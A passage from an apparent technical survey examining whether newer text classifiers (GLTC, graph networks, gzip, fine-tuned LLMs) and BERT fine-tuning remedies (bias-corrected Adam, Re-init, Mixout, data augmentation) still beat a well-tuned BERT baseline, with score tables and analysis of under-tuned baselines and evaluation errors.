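On ohsumed, GLTC's lead shrinks from 11.4 points to 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4, and then becomes a deficit of 1.7. GLTC's own score is the same in every row. With the formula from the start of the report, and BERT at 3.5e-5 as the properly tuned baseline, the reported margin splits into

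11.4 = −1.7 + 13.1.

The 13.1 points are the difference between the two BERT scores, and they are larger than the whole reported lead.

The results on MR and R52 are clearer than those on ohsumed. GLTC leads BERT on these two datasets only when compared with the BERT score in its own paper. It scores below every other BERT-base result in the table, by at least 5.4 points on MR and 0.4 on R52. On R8, where all the models make few errors, GLTC and BERT are practically level.

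The scores come from different papers, so these differences are not quite retuned margins. Yin and colleagues may also have prepared the texts differently. If their version was harder to classify, it may have lowered both GLTC's and BERT's scores. Measuring a retuned margin would require running both models on the same version of the texts and searching BERT's settings. Still, the table shows that an 11-point lead over BERT on ohsumed depends on an unusually low BERT score.

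### Why the low score is hard to explain

Scherp and colleagues suspect that the BERT model in the GLTC paper was poorly tuned, perhaps with too high a learning rate. They could not check this because they found no learning rate in the paper or its supplementary material. In their own runs, moderate changes in the learning rate moved accuracy on ohsumed by 2 to 3 points, so the rate would have to be much worse to lower accuracy by 13 points.

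Very unsuitable learning rates can lower accuracy that much. Lin and colleagues normally train the BERT part of BertGCN at 1e-5 and the graph part at 1e-3. When they used the same rate for both parts in the RoBERTa version, training failed and validation accuracy on 20ng dropped from 94.7% to 10.3%. However, they attribute the failure to the way their method stores document vectors between updates, which a plain BERT model doesn't do.

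The GLTC paper's BERT scores also suggest that something went wrong. On R52, ohsumed and MR, they are within a point of the scores for logistic regression on word counts, which has no pretraining and ignores word order. Scherp and colleagues report results for a BERT model without information about word order. That model still scored 65.18 on ohsumed and 80.35 on MR, over 4 points more than the GLTC paper's BERT on each. A poor learning rate could explain such weak results, but so could a programming error or training that ended too early.

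Preprocessing is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues report that ohsumed abstracts average about 136 words, less than half of Galke and Scherp's 285, although both papers list the same numbers of training and test texts. *TextRGNN* (2021), a paper on another graph method, also gives 136 for ohsumed, and 20 instead of 25 for MR. Both teams most likely removed words before counting. This may do little harm to a method based on word co-occurrence, but it may hurt BERT more because BERT learned from complete sentences.

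The usual preprocessing for graph methods probably can't explain the whole gap, however. Lin and colleagues preprocessed their texts the same way as TextGCN, an influential graph method from 2019, and their BERT baseline still reached 70.5 on ohsumed and 85.7 on MR, about 10 points above the GLTC paper's BERT on each dataset.

Scores on 20ng also depend on whether researchers keep the headers and footers of the newsgroup posts. Scherp and colleagues cite a comparison by Wahba and colleagues in which keeping them raised performance by 17%. Scherp and colleagues left those results out of their tables because Wahba and colleagues had divided the data differently.

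### Different scores at the same learning rate

Learning rate alone doesn't explain the differences, because scores also vary between papers that used the same rate. Of the two RoBERTa runs at 4e-5 in the table, Scherp and colleagues' scored 3.0 points higher on 20ng and 4.4 higher on ohsumed, while Lin and colleagues' scored 0.7 higher on MR. The two BERT-base runs at 1e-5 differ by 1.8 points on ohsumed and by less than 1 on the other datasets. Batch size, preprocessing, software and random seeds could all contribute to such gaps.

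But the survey may list the wrong learning rates for Lin and colleagues' baselines. Their paper gives a rate of 1e-5 for the BERT model inside BertGCN but leaves the details of the baselines to supplementary material, and their published code fine-tunes plain BERT with a separate script that has its own settings. The survey lists their RoBERTa run at 4e-5, but its scores are within a point of the ConTextING paper's RoBERTa run at 1e-5 on every dataset except MR, where it is 2.3 points higher. If Lin and colleagues also used 1e-5, the learning rate could explain most of the gap between their RoBERTa scores and Scherp and colleagues'.

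A better baseline doesn't always erase a lead. On 20ng, BertGCN scored 89.3, 4.0 points above the BERT score in its own paper and 2.0 above BERT at 3.5e-5. On ohsumed, its lead of 2.3 points becomes a deficit of 0.7. BertGCN may be at a disadvantage here, because its training starts from a BERT model that Lin and colleagues have already fine-tuned on the dataset, and better settings for that step could improve BertGCN too. But it may also have an advantage, because it uses the test texts, without their labels, during training, and plain BERT does not.

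### How the 3.5e-5 rate was chosen

Scherp and colleagues don't say which data they used to choose the learning rate of 3.5e-5. They mention a validation set (a random 20% of the training texts) only for separate experiments in which a text can have several labels. If they chose the rate by its test scores, BERT's 73.54 on ohsumed is probably somewhat too high, and GLTC's 1.7-point deficit somewhat too large.

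This matters little for the main result. In the 5e-5 run, which uses settings from the earlier paper, GLTC's lead on ohsumed falls from 11.4 points to 0.4, and GLTC trails BERT by 6.3 points on MR. Only the claim that BERT is ahead on ohsumed depends on the 3.5e-5 run.

In one case among the experiments with several labels per text, Scherp and colleagues' own BERT has the low score. They chose its settings, including a learning rate of 5e-5, on one collection of Reuters stories and reused most of those settings on the other datasets. They then compared their results with published ones using two versions of F1, which penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common labels dominate it, while Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight.

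On a dataset of *New York Times* articles, Scherp and colleagues' BERT-base had a Macro-F1 of 58.36. The paper that introduced HGCLR, a classifier that uses the hierarchy of labels, reported 65.62 for BERT with a learning rate of 3e-5. The Micro-F1 scores were closer, at 77.35 and 78.24. On RCV1-V2, another news dataset, Scherp and colleagues' Macro-F1 was more than 6 points below two published BERT scores, from runs with learning rates of 3e-5 and 2e-5. They suggest the learning rate as a possible reason. HGCLR's Macro-F1 on the *New York Times* articles is 67.96, which is 2.3 points above the BERT score in its own paper and 9.6 points above Scherp and colleagues' score.

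## Do newer text classifiers beat a well-tuned BERT?

Most newer text classifiers do not beat a well-tuned BERT on the five datasets from the previous section. Some do, by up to 5.5 points, but few beat it on all five. The main evidence is a table in which Scherp and colleagues compare almost 60 classifiers.

### The rival families

The simplest rivals to BERT are bag-of-words models, which represent a text by how often each word occurs and ignore word order. Most versions weight the counts by TF-IDF, a factor that shrinks as a word appears in more documents, so "the" counts for almost nothing. Logistic regression gives each word a weight for each label, adds up the weighted counts and converts the sums into probabilities. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also adds up weighted counts, but it is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between labels. WideMLP, a multilayer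 perceptron that Galke and Scherp tested, puts one large layer of units between the counts and the labels, so it can learn from combinations of words.

Graph methods first turn the texts into a network. In TextGCN, which Yao, Mao and Luo introduced in 2019, every word and every document is a node. Two words get a link if they occur close together more often than chance predicts. The strength of the link is their pointwise mutual information,

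PMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))],

where p(i, j) is the share of short stretches of text that contain both words and p(i) is the share that contain word i. Each document also has links to its own words, with TF-IDF values as strengths. A graph neural network then updates every node by mixing in its neighbours:

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

Here H holds one vector per node, Â holds the scaled link strengths, W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two such steps, a document's vector contains information from other documents that share its words.

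Like BertGCN, the original TextGCN uses the unlabelled test texts during training, so its users must retrain it for every new batch of texts. Scherp and colleagues compare only versions trained without the test texts, and TextGCN scores notably lower when trained this way.

Large generative models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A user can turn one into a classifier by describing the task in a prompt and adding a few labelled examples, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user can instead fine-tune the model on the training set, as with BERT.

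### The comparison

Scherp and colleagues covered methods published up to May 2026. They took most scores from earlier papers and ran the remaining models themselves, averaging five runs with different seeds. To keep the scores comparable, they excluded papers whose authors used other datasets or measures, changed the number of labels, made their own train/test split or didn't report one, trained on fewer examples, or added outside data.

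The table below shows some of the results. The BERT row is their run at a learning rate of 3.5e-5, and a dash means they had no comparable score.

| Method | Family | 20ng | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | bag of words | 83.70 | 93.33 | 90.65 | 61.14 | 76.28 |
| SVM on groups of up to three words | bag of words | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
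| WideMLP with TF-IDF | bag of words | 84.20 | 97.08 | 93.67 | 66.06 | 76.32 |
| TextGCN | graph | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
| HeteGCN | graph | 84.59 | 97.17 | 93.89 | 63.79 | 75.62 |
| TextSSL | graph | 85.26 | 97.81 | 95.48 | 70.59 | 79.74 |
| MHGAT | graph | 92.68 | 97.65 | 94.78 | 72.88 | 78.09 |
| BERT-base | BERT-style | 87.31 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| DeBERTa-base | BERT-style | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |
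| AM-RoBERTa | BERT-style | 90.32 | 98.97 | 98.12 | 73.89 | 89.75 |
| GPT-3.5, selected examples and voting | generative | – | 98.78 | 96.95 | – | 92.39 |
| RGPT, seven Llama 2 models | generative | – | – | – | 77.41 | – |

Logistic regression beats TextGCN by 1.3 to 4.8 points on every dataset except R8. Both sets of scores come from the paper that introduced HeteGCN, so differences between research groups can't explain the result. The SVM beats TextGCN on all five datasets. Scherp and colleagues left the SVM at its default settings, so extra tuning can't explain that result.

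They list 14 graph methods, 12 of them without a BERT-style component. Only two of these 12 beat BERT on any dataset. MHGAT does so by 5.4 points on 20ng, and ESGNN by 0.04 on R8. On MR, the best of the 12 reaches 80.9, almost 6 points below BERT. Word order probably accounts for much of that gap. Most graph methods discard it, and the previous section's BERT model without word order also scored only about 80 on MR.

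Scherp and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason for the weak results. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no transformation of a text can add information about its label, so a graph built only from the texts adds none. The theorem limits only what an ideal classifier could learn, though, and a graph might still help a real one find patterns in 3,357 abstracts. BERT does, however, have extra information from its pretraining. Graphs are more useful when their links add information beyond the texts, such as citations between papers.

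### Leads over weaker baselines

Some newer methods build on BERT or RoBERTa. ConTextING-RoBERTa combines RoBERTa with a graph network. AM-BERT and AM-RoBERTa add two matrices to the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly the words of a text influence one another. One matrix is based on key phrases and the other on grammatical dependencies.

Each of these methods beats the plain model in its developers' paper on all five datasets. The table compares those leads with each method's lead over Scherp and colleagues' runs of the same plain models, which used learning rates of 3.5e-5 for BERT and 4e-5 for RoBERTa.

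| Method and baseline | 20ng | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-BERT, own paper's BERT | +3.8 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
| AM-BERT, Scherp and colleagues' BERT | +1.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| ConTextING, own paper's RoBERTa | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +2.4 |
| ConTextING, Scherp and colleagues' RoBERTa | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| AM-RoBERTa, own paper's RoBERTa | +6.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
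| AM-RoBERTa, Scherp and colleagues' RoBERTa | +3.5 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.1 |

AM-BERT keeps a notable lead only on 20ng, and ConTextING keeps one only on MR. AM-RoBERTa does better, staying ahead on four datasets, although its lead on 20ng falls by almost half and its lead on ohsumed disappears.

The AM-RoBERTa paper probably does not report a new run of the RoBERTa baseline. Its five baseline scores match those in the BertGCN paper to every printed digit, and it gives no learning rate. The paper also uses special preprocessing, which could account for part of the reported 6.5-point gain on 20ng and part of the 3.5 points that remain.

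Fine-tuned generative models can also look better than they are when the BERT they are compared with scores low. In a 2024 paper, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and reached 68.02 on ohsumed, 2.3 points above their own BERT at 65.71. Scherp and colleagues' BERT scored 71.46 at the same learning rate of 5e-5, 3.4 points above Llama 3.

### The leads that remain

MHGAT has the highest 20ng score in the comparison. It connects words and documents through hyperedges, which can join more than two nodes, and some of these hyperedges encode where a word occurs in the text. Its 5.4-point lead over BERT is far too large to come from the choice of test posts, since a score near 90% on 7,532 posts has a standard error of only about 0.35 points. But Scherp and colleagues could not check the result, because they found no source code and could not reach the developers.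 Scores on 20ng also depend heavily on the treatment of headers and footers. On the other four datasets, MHGAT trails BERT by 0.5 to 8.8 points.

RGPT is the best method on ohsumed. Its developers fine-tuned seven Llama 2 models in sequence using boosting, which gives more weight to texts that earlier models misclassified. RGPT leads BERT by 3.9 points and DeBERTa by 1.5. The lead over DeBERTa is less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points on 4,043 abstracts. RGPT also uses seven large models, while BERT and DeBERTa are each a single small one. Boosting alone does not seem to be enough, because the same procedure with RoBERTa in place of Llama 2 reached 74.70, slightly below the 75.08 of Scherp and colleagues' single RoBERTa.

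GPT-3.5 has the best MR score, 5.5 points above BERT and 2.3 above T5, the strongest of the smaller models on this dataset. It is prompted to list clues in the text, then give its reasoning, then choose a label. For each text, a RoBERTa model picks the 16 most similar training examples per label, and the final answer is a majority vote over several runs. The method therefore draws on a much larger labelled collection than the few examples in each prompt. With randomly chosen examples and a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 still scored 89.15 on MR, 2.3 points above BERT, but it scored 6.6 points below BERT on R8 and 5.6 below on R52. The pretraining data of generative models may also have included test texts, a risk that Scherp and colleagues mention for such benchmarks in general.

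### Were the methods tuned alike?

Nobody gave these winners and BERT the same tuning budget. Scherp and colleagues tuned their own BERT-style models by hand, with learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5 and batch sizes from 4 to 128, but they don't report how many combinations they tried. They list the winners' published scores without describing how those models were tuned, so some scores may come from a long search and others from a single run.

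Some of Scherp and colleagues' own models may also be under-tuned. They settled on a learning rate of 1e-5 for both BERT-large and ALBERT, which is the lowest they tried, so the best rate for either model could be even lower. This might explain why BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, scored 1.5 points below BERT-base on 20ng. They offer other explanations, including that the smaller model already has enough capacity and that BERT-large is harder to fine-tune on small datasets. They don't describe a learning-rate search for T5 or the similar model BART, which they trained at 5e-5.

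The gaps above can also make BERT look too good because, as in the GLTC comparison, BERT gets a new score while its rival keeps its published one. Picking the highest of many published scores has the opposite effect, because that score is partly luck. The comparison is better evidence against large claimed leads over BERT than for a precise ranking.

### Simple models in earlier comparisons

Doubts about complicated text classifiers predate most of these methods. *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification* (Adhikari, Ram and colleagues, 2019) compared four more complicated or specialized networks with a single-layer BiLSTM without attention. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes text in both directions. The team rebuilt HAN, XML-CNN and KimCNN, and used the original code for SGM. They trained the networks for 30 epochs with five seeds.

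| Model | Reuters (F1) | AAPD (F1) | IMDB (accuracy) | Yelp 2014 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.8 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Linear SVM | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| HAN, rebuilt | 85.2 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 67.9 |
| BiLSTM | 84.9 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| BiLSTM with regularization | 87.0 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 68.7 |

Reuters and AAPD (research abstracts) allow several labels per text, while IMDB and Yelp contain reviews with one rating each. Regularization is meant to reduce overfitting, for example by randomly dropping words and connections during training. With it, the BiLSTM beat the rebuilt HAN on all four datasets, although HAN has separate components for words and sentences. Two scores from the original papers were higher than the BiLSTM's. SGM scored 71.0 on AAPD, which Adhikari and colleagues could not reproduce, and HAN scored 70.5 on Yelp 2014, but on a different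 split of the reviews.

The linear SVM did well on topics, beating HAN on Reuters and AAPD, but badly on ratings, where it was about 9 points behind HAN on IMDB. Adhikari and colleagues report tuning all the baselines, yet they ran the SVM and logistic regression at default settings, so both might do better with tuning. Both are linear models of the same TF-IDF values, so the 11-point gap between them on Reuters suggests that the defaults suited logistic regression poorly. SGM may have had a similar disadvantage on Reuters, where it scored only 78.8 with the settings from its original paper.

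*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) compared a linear SVM with default settings against published BERT scores on seven datasets. The averages were almost equal, at 87.8 for the SVM and 88.1 for BERT. BERT led on all four English datasets, by 0.8 to 6.0 points, but the SVM led on news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, where BERT's English pretraining gave it less of an advantage.

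### The gzip classifier

Opitz took the BERT scores from *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (2023), a paper that had just attracted wide attention. In it, Jiang, Yang and colleagues presented a classifier built from the file compression program gzip, with no trained weights. They reported that it beat BERT on five datasets in languages or scripts outside BERT's pretraining.

The idea is that gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. The program compresses each text alone and then both joined together. Let s be the smaller of the two separate sizes, l the larger one and j the size of the joined text. The normalized compression distance between the texts is

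d = (j − s) / l.

Suppose one text compresses to 100 bytes and the other to 120. If the joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance is 50/120, or 0.42. If the texts have little in common and the joined text compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92. To classify a new text, the program computes its distance to every training text, finds the k nearest ones, and chooses the most common label among them.

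Jiang and colleagues set k to 2. Two neighbours either have the same label or tie, so a working classifier needs a rule for breaking ties. Jiang and colleagues instead reported the "maximum possible" accuracy, which counted a tie as correct if either label was right. This method can't be used to classify new texts because it requires knowing the correct label.

The published accuracy counts a test text as correct if either of its two neighbours has the right label. When exactly one does, breaking the tie at random would give the right answer half the time on average. For Kinyarwanda news, random tie-breaking lowers accuracy from 89.1% to 82.8%. This drop of 6.3 percentage points is half the share of texts with exactly one correctly labelled neighbour, so these ties make up 12.6% of the test set, or about one text in eight. Both neighbours have the right label for another 76.5%.

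Opitz recalculated the scores in two ways, first by breaking ties at random and then by using only the nearest neighbour.

| Dataset | gzip, either label counts | gzip, random ties | gzip, nearest neighbour | BERT | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
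| 20ng | 68.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| ohsumed | 48.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 74.1 | 68.1 |
| R8 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| R52 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.0 | 94.9 |

With either correction, gzip scores below BERT on all seven datasets, although the two are nearly level on Kinyarwanda news when gzip uses the nearest neighbour. Gzip also has no clear advantage over simpler measures of similarity. A distance based on the share of words that two texts have in common beat gzip on six of the seven datasets when Opitz used the nearest neighbour, and it was much faster to compute.

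Another of the five reported wins came from faulty data. On a set of Filipino posts about dengue fever, gzip scored 99.8% and BERT 97.9%, but Opitz found that the training and test texts appeared to be identical. On the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the user selfhwa had raised the problem in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, and the user sabilmakbar corrected the loading script in *Fix the file pointer in Dataset Loading for Test Split*. The correction reduced the test set from 4,015 texts to 500. When every test text has an exact copy in the training set, a nearest-neighbour method only has to find the copy. Gzip scored 99.9% with one neighbour, but that score doesn't measure how well it would classify new posts.

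That leaves one of the five wins, on Chinese news written in the Latin alphabet. Gzip scored 97.5% there and BERT 95.2%. Opitz did not recalculate this result, and gzip's published score uses the same generous rule for ties.

Gzip still had some advantage with very little training data. With five examples per label and a single neighbour, it beat BERT by 34.0 to 24.0 on Kinyarwanda news and by 42.6 to 39.6 on Swahili news, but lost by 35.0 to 38.6 on Kirundi news. The linear SVM beat both on all three, with scores of 46.1, 63.9 and 59.6.

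The gzip case involved a scoring error and a data error, not an under-tuned baseline. The suspect number was gzip's high score, whereas in GLTC's case it was BERT's low score. Correcting gzip's score on Kinyarwanda news turns its 5.3-point lead over BERT into a 1.0-point deficit, with BERT's score unchanged. Jiang and colleagues had tuned their neural baselines on test data, which tends to make baseline scores too high. Their BERT scored 74.1 on ohsumed, slightly above Scherp and colleagues' run at a learning rate of 3.5e-5.

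## Do techniques for improving BERT still help when BERT is fine-tuned well?

Some techniques still help, but most help less than their developers first reported. Many researchers propose an addition to BERT, such as an extra training stage or artificial training examples, and use BERT without it as the baseline. If they train the baseline badly, any addition that makes training longer or steadier can look like an improvement. Later researchers have re-tested techniques meant to improve fine-tuning on small datasets, as well as techniques that enlarge a small training set with altered versions of its own texts.

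### Unstable training on small datasets

BERT-large could be so unstable on small datasets that some fine-tuned models did no better than always giving the most common answer. Researchers often blamed these failures on the small number of examples, or on BERT forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. One remedy was intermediate-task training. In 2018, Phang, Févry and Bowman used it to fine-tune BERT on a large labelled dataset before the small one. Another was Lee, Cho and Kang's Mixout, which keeps resetting randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values during training. Howard and Ruder had earlier proposed layer-wise learning rates, which are lower for the layers nearer the input because these hold more general information.

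*Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found simpler causes of this instability in the training procedure. Common software left out a step of the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), and the usual three epochs were often too few. Both papers studied BERT-large. Mosbach and colleagues did not see the instability in BERT-base, the version behind most BERT scores in the previous sections.

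### The step that BERTAdam left out

Researchers usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, a refinement of the simple update rule w ← w − ηg. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. If the gradient is 1 at every update, m is only 0.1 after the first update and v only 0.001, although both should be 1. Adam corrects this bias by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the number of the update. It then changes the weight as follows:

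w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Devlin and colleagues' version, known as BERTAdam, skipped the correction. In the example, it would divide 0.1 by √0.001 and get 3.2 instead of 1, which makes the first update 3.2 times too large. In general (ignoring ε), skipping the correction has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by

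(1 − β₁^t) / √(1 − β₂^t).

The next table gives this factor for runs of three epochs with a batch size of 32, where the learning rate warms up over the first tenth of the updates. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, and MNLI, a dataset for the same kind of task, has about 392,000.

| Update | Point in training | Step size relative to corrected Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first update | 3.2 |
| 12 | largest error | 6.6 |
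| 23 | end of warm-up on RTE | 6.0 |
| 234 | end of training on RTE | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | early in warm-up on MNLI | 1.3 |
| 3,675 | end of warm-up on MNLI | 1.01 |

A run on RTE ends long before the error has faded. At the end of warm-up, a nominal learning rate of 2e-5 is effectively 1.2e-4. On MNLI, the error is almost gone by the end of warm-up.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with and without the correction, using 50 random seeds on each of four small datasets. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to random guessing. These models had a high loss even on the training examples, so they had failed to learn the task. Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients in the lower layers of failed models were close to zero, which left those layers almost unchanged. On the full MNLI dataset, accuracy was almost the same without the correction (87.0%) as with it (86.9%).

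Several widely used libraries adopted BERTAdam. Hugging Face's Transformers library made corrected Adam the default in July 2019, so two papers with the same reported learning rate may have used different step sizes.

Later work on pretraining supports the view that Adam's bias correction mainly changes the learning rate. In *Simplifying Adam*, Laing and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters at a range of learning rates. With a warm-up and the best learning rate, the model did equally well with or without the correction, but at Adam's usual values of β₁ and β₂, leaving it out made the results more sensitive to the learning rate. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) also reports that the correction matters less than the starting values of m and v. These results don't contradict the findings on RTE, which came from very short runs at a fixed learning rate.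 Mosbach and colleagues note that training longer at a lower rate also makes fine-tuning much more stable.

### Longer training

Many researchers trained for three epochs, whatever the size of the dataset, because Devlin and colleagues had recommended it. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 32, that gives only 96 updates. Zhang and colleagues cut several datasets down to 1,000 examples and tried between 200 and 3,200 updates. They chose the number of updates on validation data and then trained with 20 seeds. On the reduced MNLI, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.5%, with the Adam correction already included in both scores.

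Longer training also removed most of the benefit of Re-init, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. Re-init resets the top layers of BERT to random values before fine-tuning, because these layers may be too specialized for the pretraining task. The table compares plain BERT with Re-init at both training lengths. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing; in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question; and in STS-B, how similar two sentences are.

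| Dataset | Plain BERT, 3 epochs | Plain BERT, longer | Re-init's lead, 3 epochs | Re-init's lead, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 67.5 | +14.2 | +1.3 |
| MRPC, 1,000 examples | 80.5 | 83.8 | +4.1 | +2.2 |
| QNLI, 1,000 examples | 78.6 | 81.4 | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.4 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| STS-B, 1,000 examples | 84.7 | 88.0 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| CoLA, 1,000 examples | 45.9 | 48.8 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
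| RTE, all examples | 69.5 | 72.3 | +3.1 | +0.8 |

On MNLI, the 14.2-point gap shrank by 12.9 points once plain BERT had enough updates. But longer training lowered plain BERT's average by 0.3 points on the full MRPC dataset and by 0.6 points on the full CoLA dataset.

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause the failures. They drew 1,000 examples each from MRPC, CoLA and QNLI and trained with 25 seeds. With three epochs of training, many runs failed. When they used as many updates as for the full dataset, only one run failed, on CoLA, so the failures came from too few updates rather than too few examples. The models were still less accurate than those trained on all the data.

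### How much the earlier remedies still helped

Mosbach and colleagues proposed a simple recipe for small datasets: Adam with bias correction, a peak learning rate of 2e-5 and 20 epochs. They compared it with BERT's default recipe and with Mixout, again using 25 seeds. The table gives Mixout's average lead over BERT under each recipe.

| BERT recipe used as the baseline | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
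| Default: 3 epochs, no correction | +14.4 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| New: 20 epochs, with correction | −2.0 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

Mixout clearly beat the default BERT but clearly lost to BERT trained with the new recipe. This comparison may overstate Mixout's disadvantage, because Mixout might also gain from the new recipe. On RTE, Mixout's best run scored 74.4% and the new recipe's best run scored 71.1%, so a researcher who compared only the best runs would have preferred Mixout.

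Zhang and colleagues gave the correction to every method and searched a similar number of settings for each. They tried five values for Mixout's reset probability and six combinations for layer-wise learning rates. They trained every method for three epochs and averaged the scores over 20 seeds.

On MRPC, layer-wise learning rates raised plain BERT's score by 0.5 points, and Mixout lowered it by 0.4. On STS-B, each technique raised the score by 0.2 points, while training plain BERT for longer raised it by 0.6. Weight decay towards the pretrained weights, which Lee, Cho and Kang had found helpful, changed neither score.

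Intermediate-task training held up better. After a first round of fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT's accuracy on RTE rose from 69.5% to 81.8%. The gains were much smaller on MRPC (1.0 points), CoLA (0.9) and STS-B (0.2). Training on MNLI adds hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for the same kind of task as RTE, an advantage that better settings can't supply. The RTE test set had only 139 examples, so the 12.3-point gain amounts to about 17 more correct answers. On MRPC, with 205 test examples, the half-point differences amount to about one answer.

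### Artificial training examples

Text data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. A method called EDA inserts, deletes or swaps words, or replaces them with synonyms. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. Other methods hide some words and have a language model such as BERT or BART fill the gaps.

Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, reported large gains from data augmentation. They used ten examples per label from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews with two labels), SNIPS (voice commands with seven) and TREC (questions with six). They trained BERT-base for eight epochs and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates. If the batch size was eight or more, training on the original examples alone would have taken fewer than 100 updates on all three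 datasets, so the learning rate would never have reached its planned value. Augmentation doubled the number of examples, which gave BERT about twice as many updates.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, trained the plain baseline more carefully. They searched for a good learning rate and, where it helped, softened the training labels slightly. They also set the patience to 50, so training stopped only after 50 consecutive epochs without a better validation score. The table compares their baseline with the published scores, including a later result that used examples written by ChatGPT.

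| Model | SST-2 | SNIPS | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, Kumar and colleagues | 52.9 | 79.4 | 48.6 |
| Best augmentation, Kumar and colleagues | 58.0 | 87.2 | 67.3 |
| Examples from ChatGPT, Ubani and colleagues | 78.1 | 91.2 | 75.3 |
| Plain BERT, Piedboeuf and Langlais | 60.6 | 91.6 | 66.8 |

(Piedboeuf and Langlais's own table has SNIPS and TREC the other way round. Kumar and colleagues' scores show that the labels were swapped.)

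Better training raised plain BERT's score by 7.7 points on SST-2, 12.2 on SNIPS and 18.2 on TREC. The best older augmentation method had beaten the published baseline by 5.0, 7.9 and 18.7 points. It scores 2.6 points below the new baseline on SST-2 and 4.4 below it on SNIPS, and only 0.5 above it on TREC. These margins are rough, because the augmented models did not get the longer training. The metrics may also differ, since Piedboeuf and Langlais normally use Macro-F1 for tasks with more than two labels, while Kumar and colleagues used accuracy.

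### A control that only copies the examples

Piedboeuf and Langlais therefore ran a second experiment in which every method had the same careful training. They used five datasets, including two on irony in tweets. They trained on about 10 or 20 examples in total and repeated each experiment 15 times.

They also included a control called Copy, which repeats the original training examples unchanged. This adds no information but gives the model more updates per epoch. Altered sentences should beat exact copies if BERT learns something new from them, but only match copies if they just prolong training. The table shows average scores across the five datasets.

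| Training data | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| With exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| With older augmentation, average of six methods | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| With GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| With new GPT-3.5 examples, from a task description | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| With new GPT-3.5 examples, from a description and three samples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| With more real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

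On average, the six older methods lowered the score by 0.6 points with 10 examples and raised it by 0.3 with 20. They did help in some cases, such as SNIPS with 20 examples, where they raised the score from 80.4 to between 82.6 and 84.5. But exact copies raised it to 83.4, so even the carefully trained baseline apparently needed more updates there.

Another experiment used a few hundred validation examples as extra training data and trained for only four to eight epochs. Copying existing examples raised the average score from 75.8 to 78.6, more than any augmentation method did, including generating new ones with GPT-3.5. This fits the explanation that augmentation helps mainly by prolonging training.

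Piedboeuf and Langlais did not test how much patience, the learning-rate search and the softened labels each contributed. Their results cover only BERT-base on short English texts, with the same number of training examples for each label. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020) had already reported that popular augmentation methods did not consistently improve pretrained models on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples.

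### New examples from a language model

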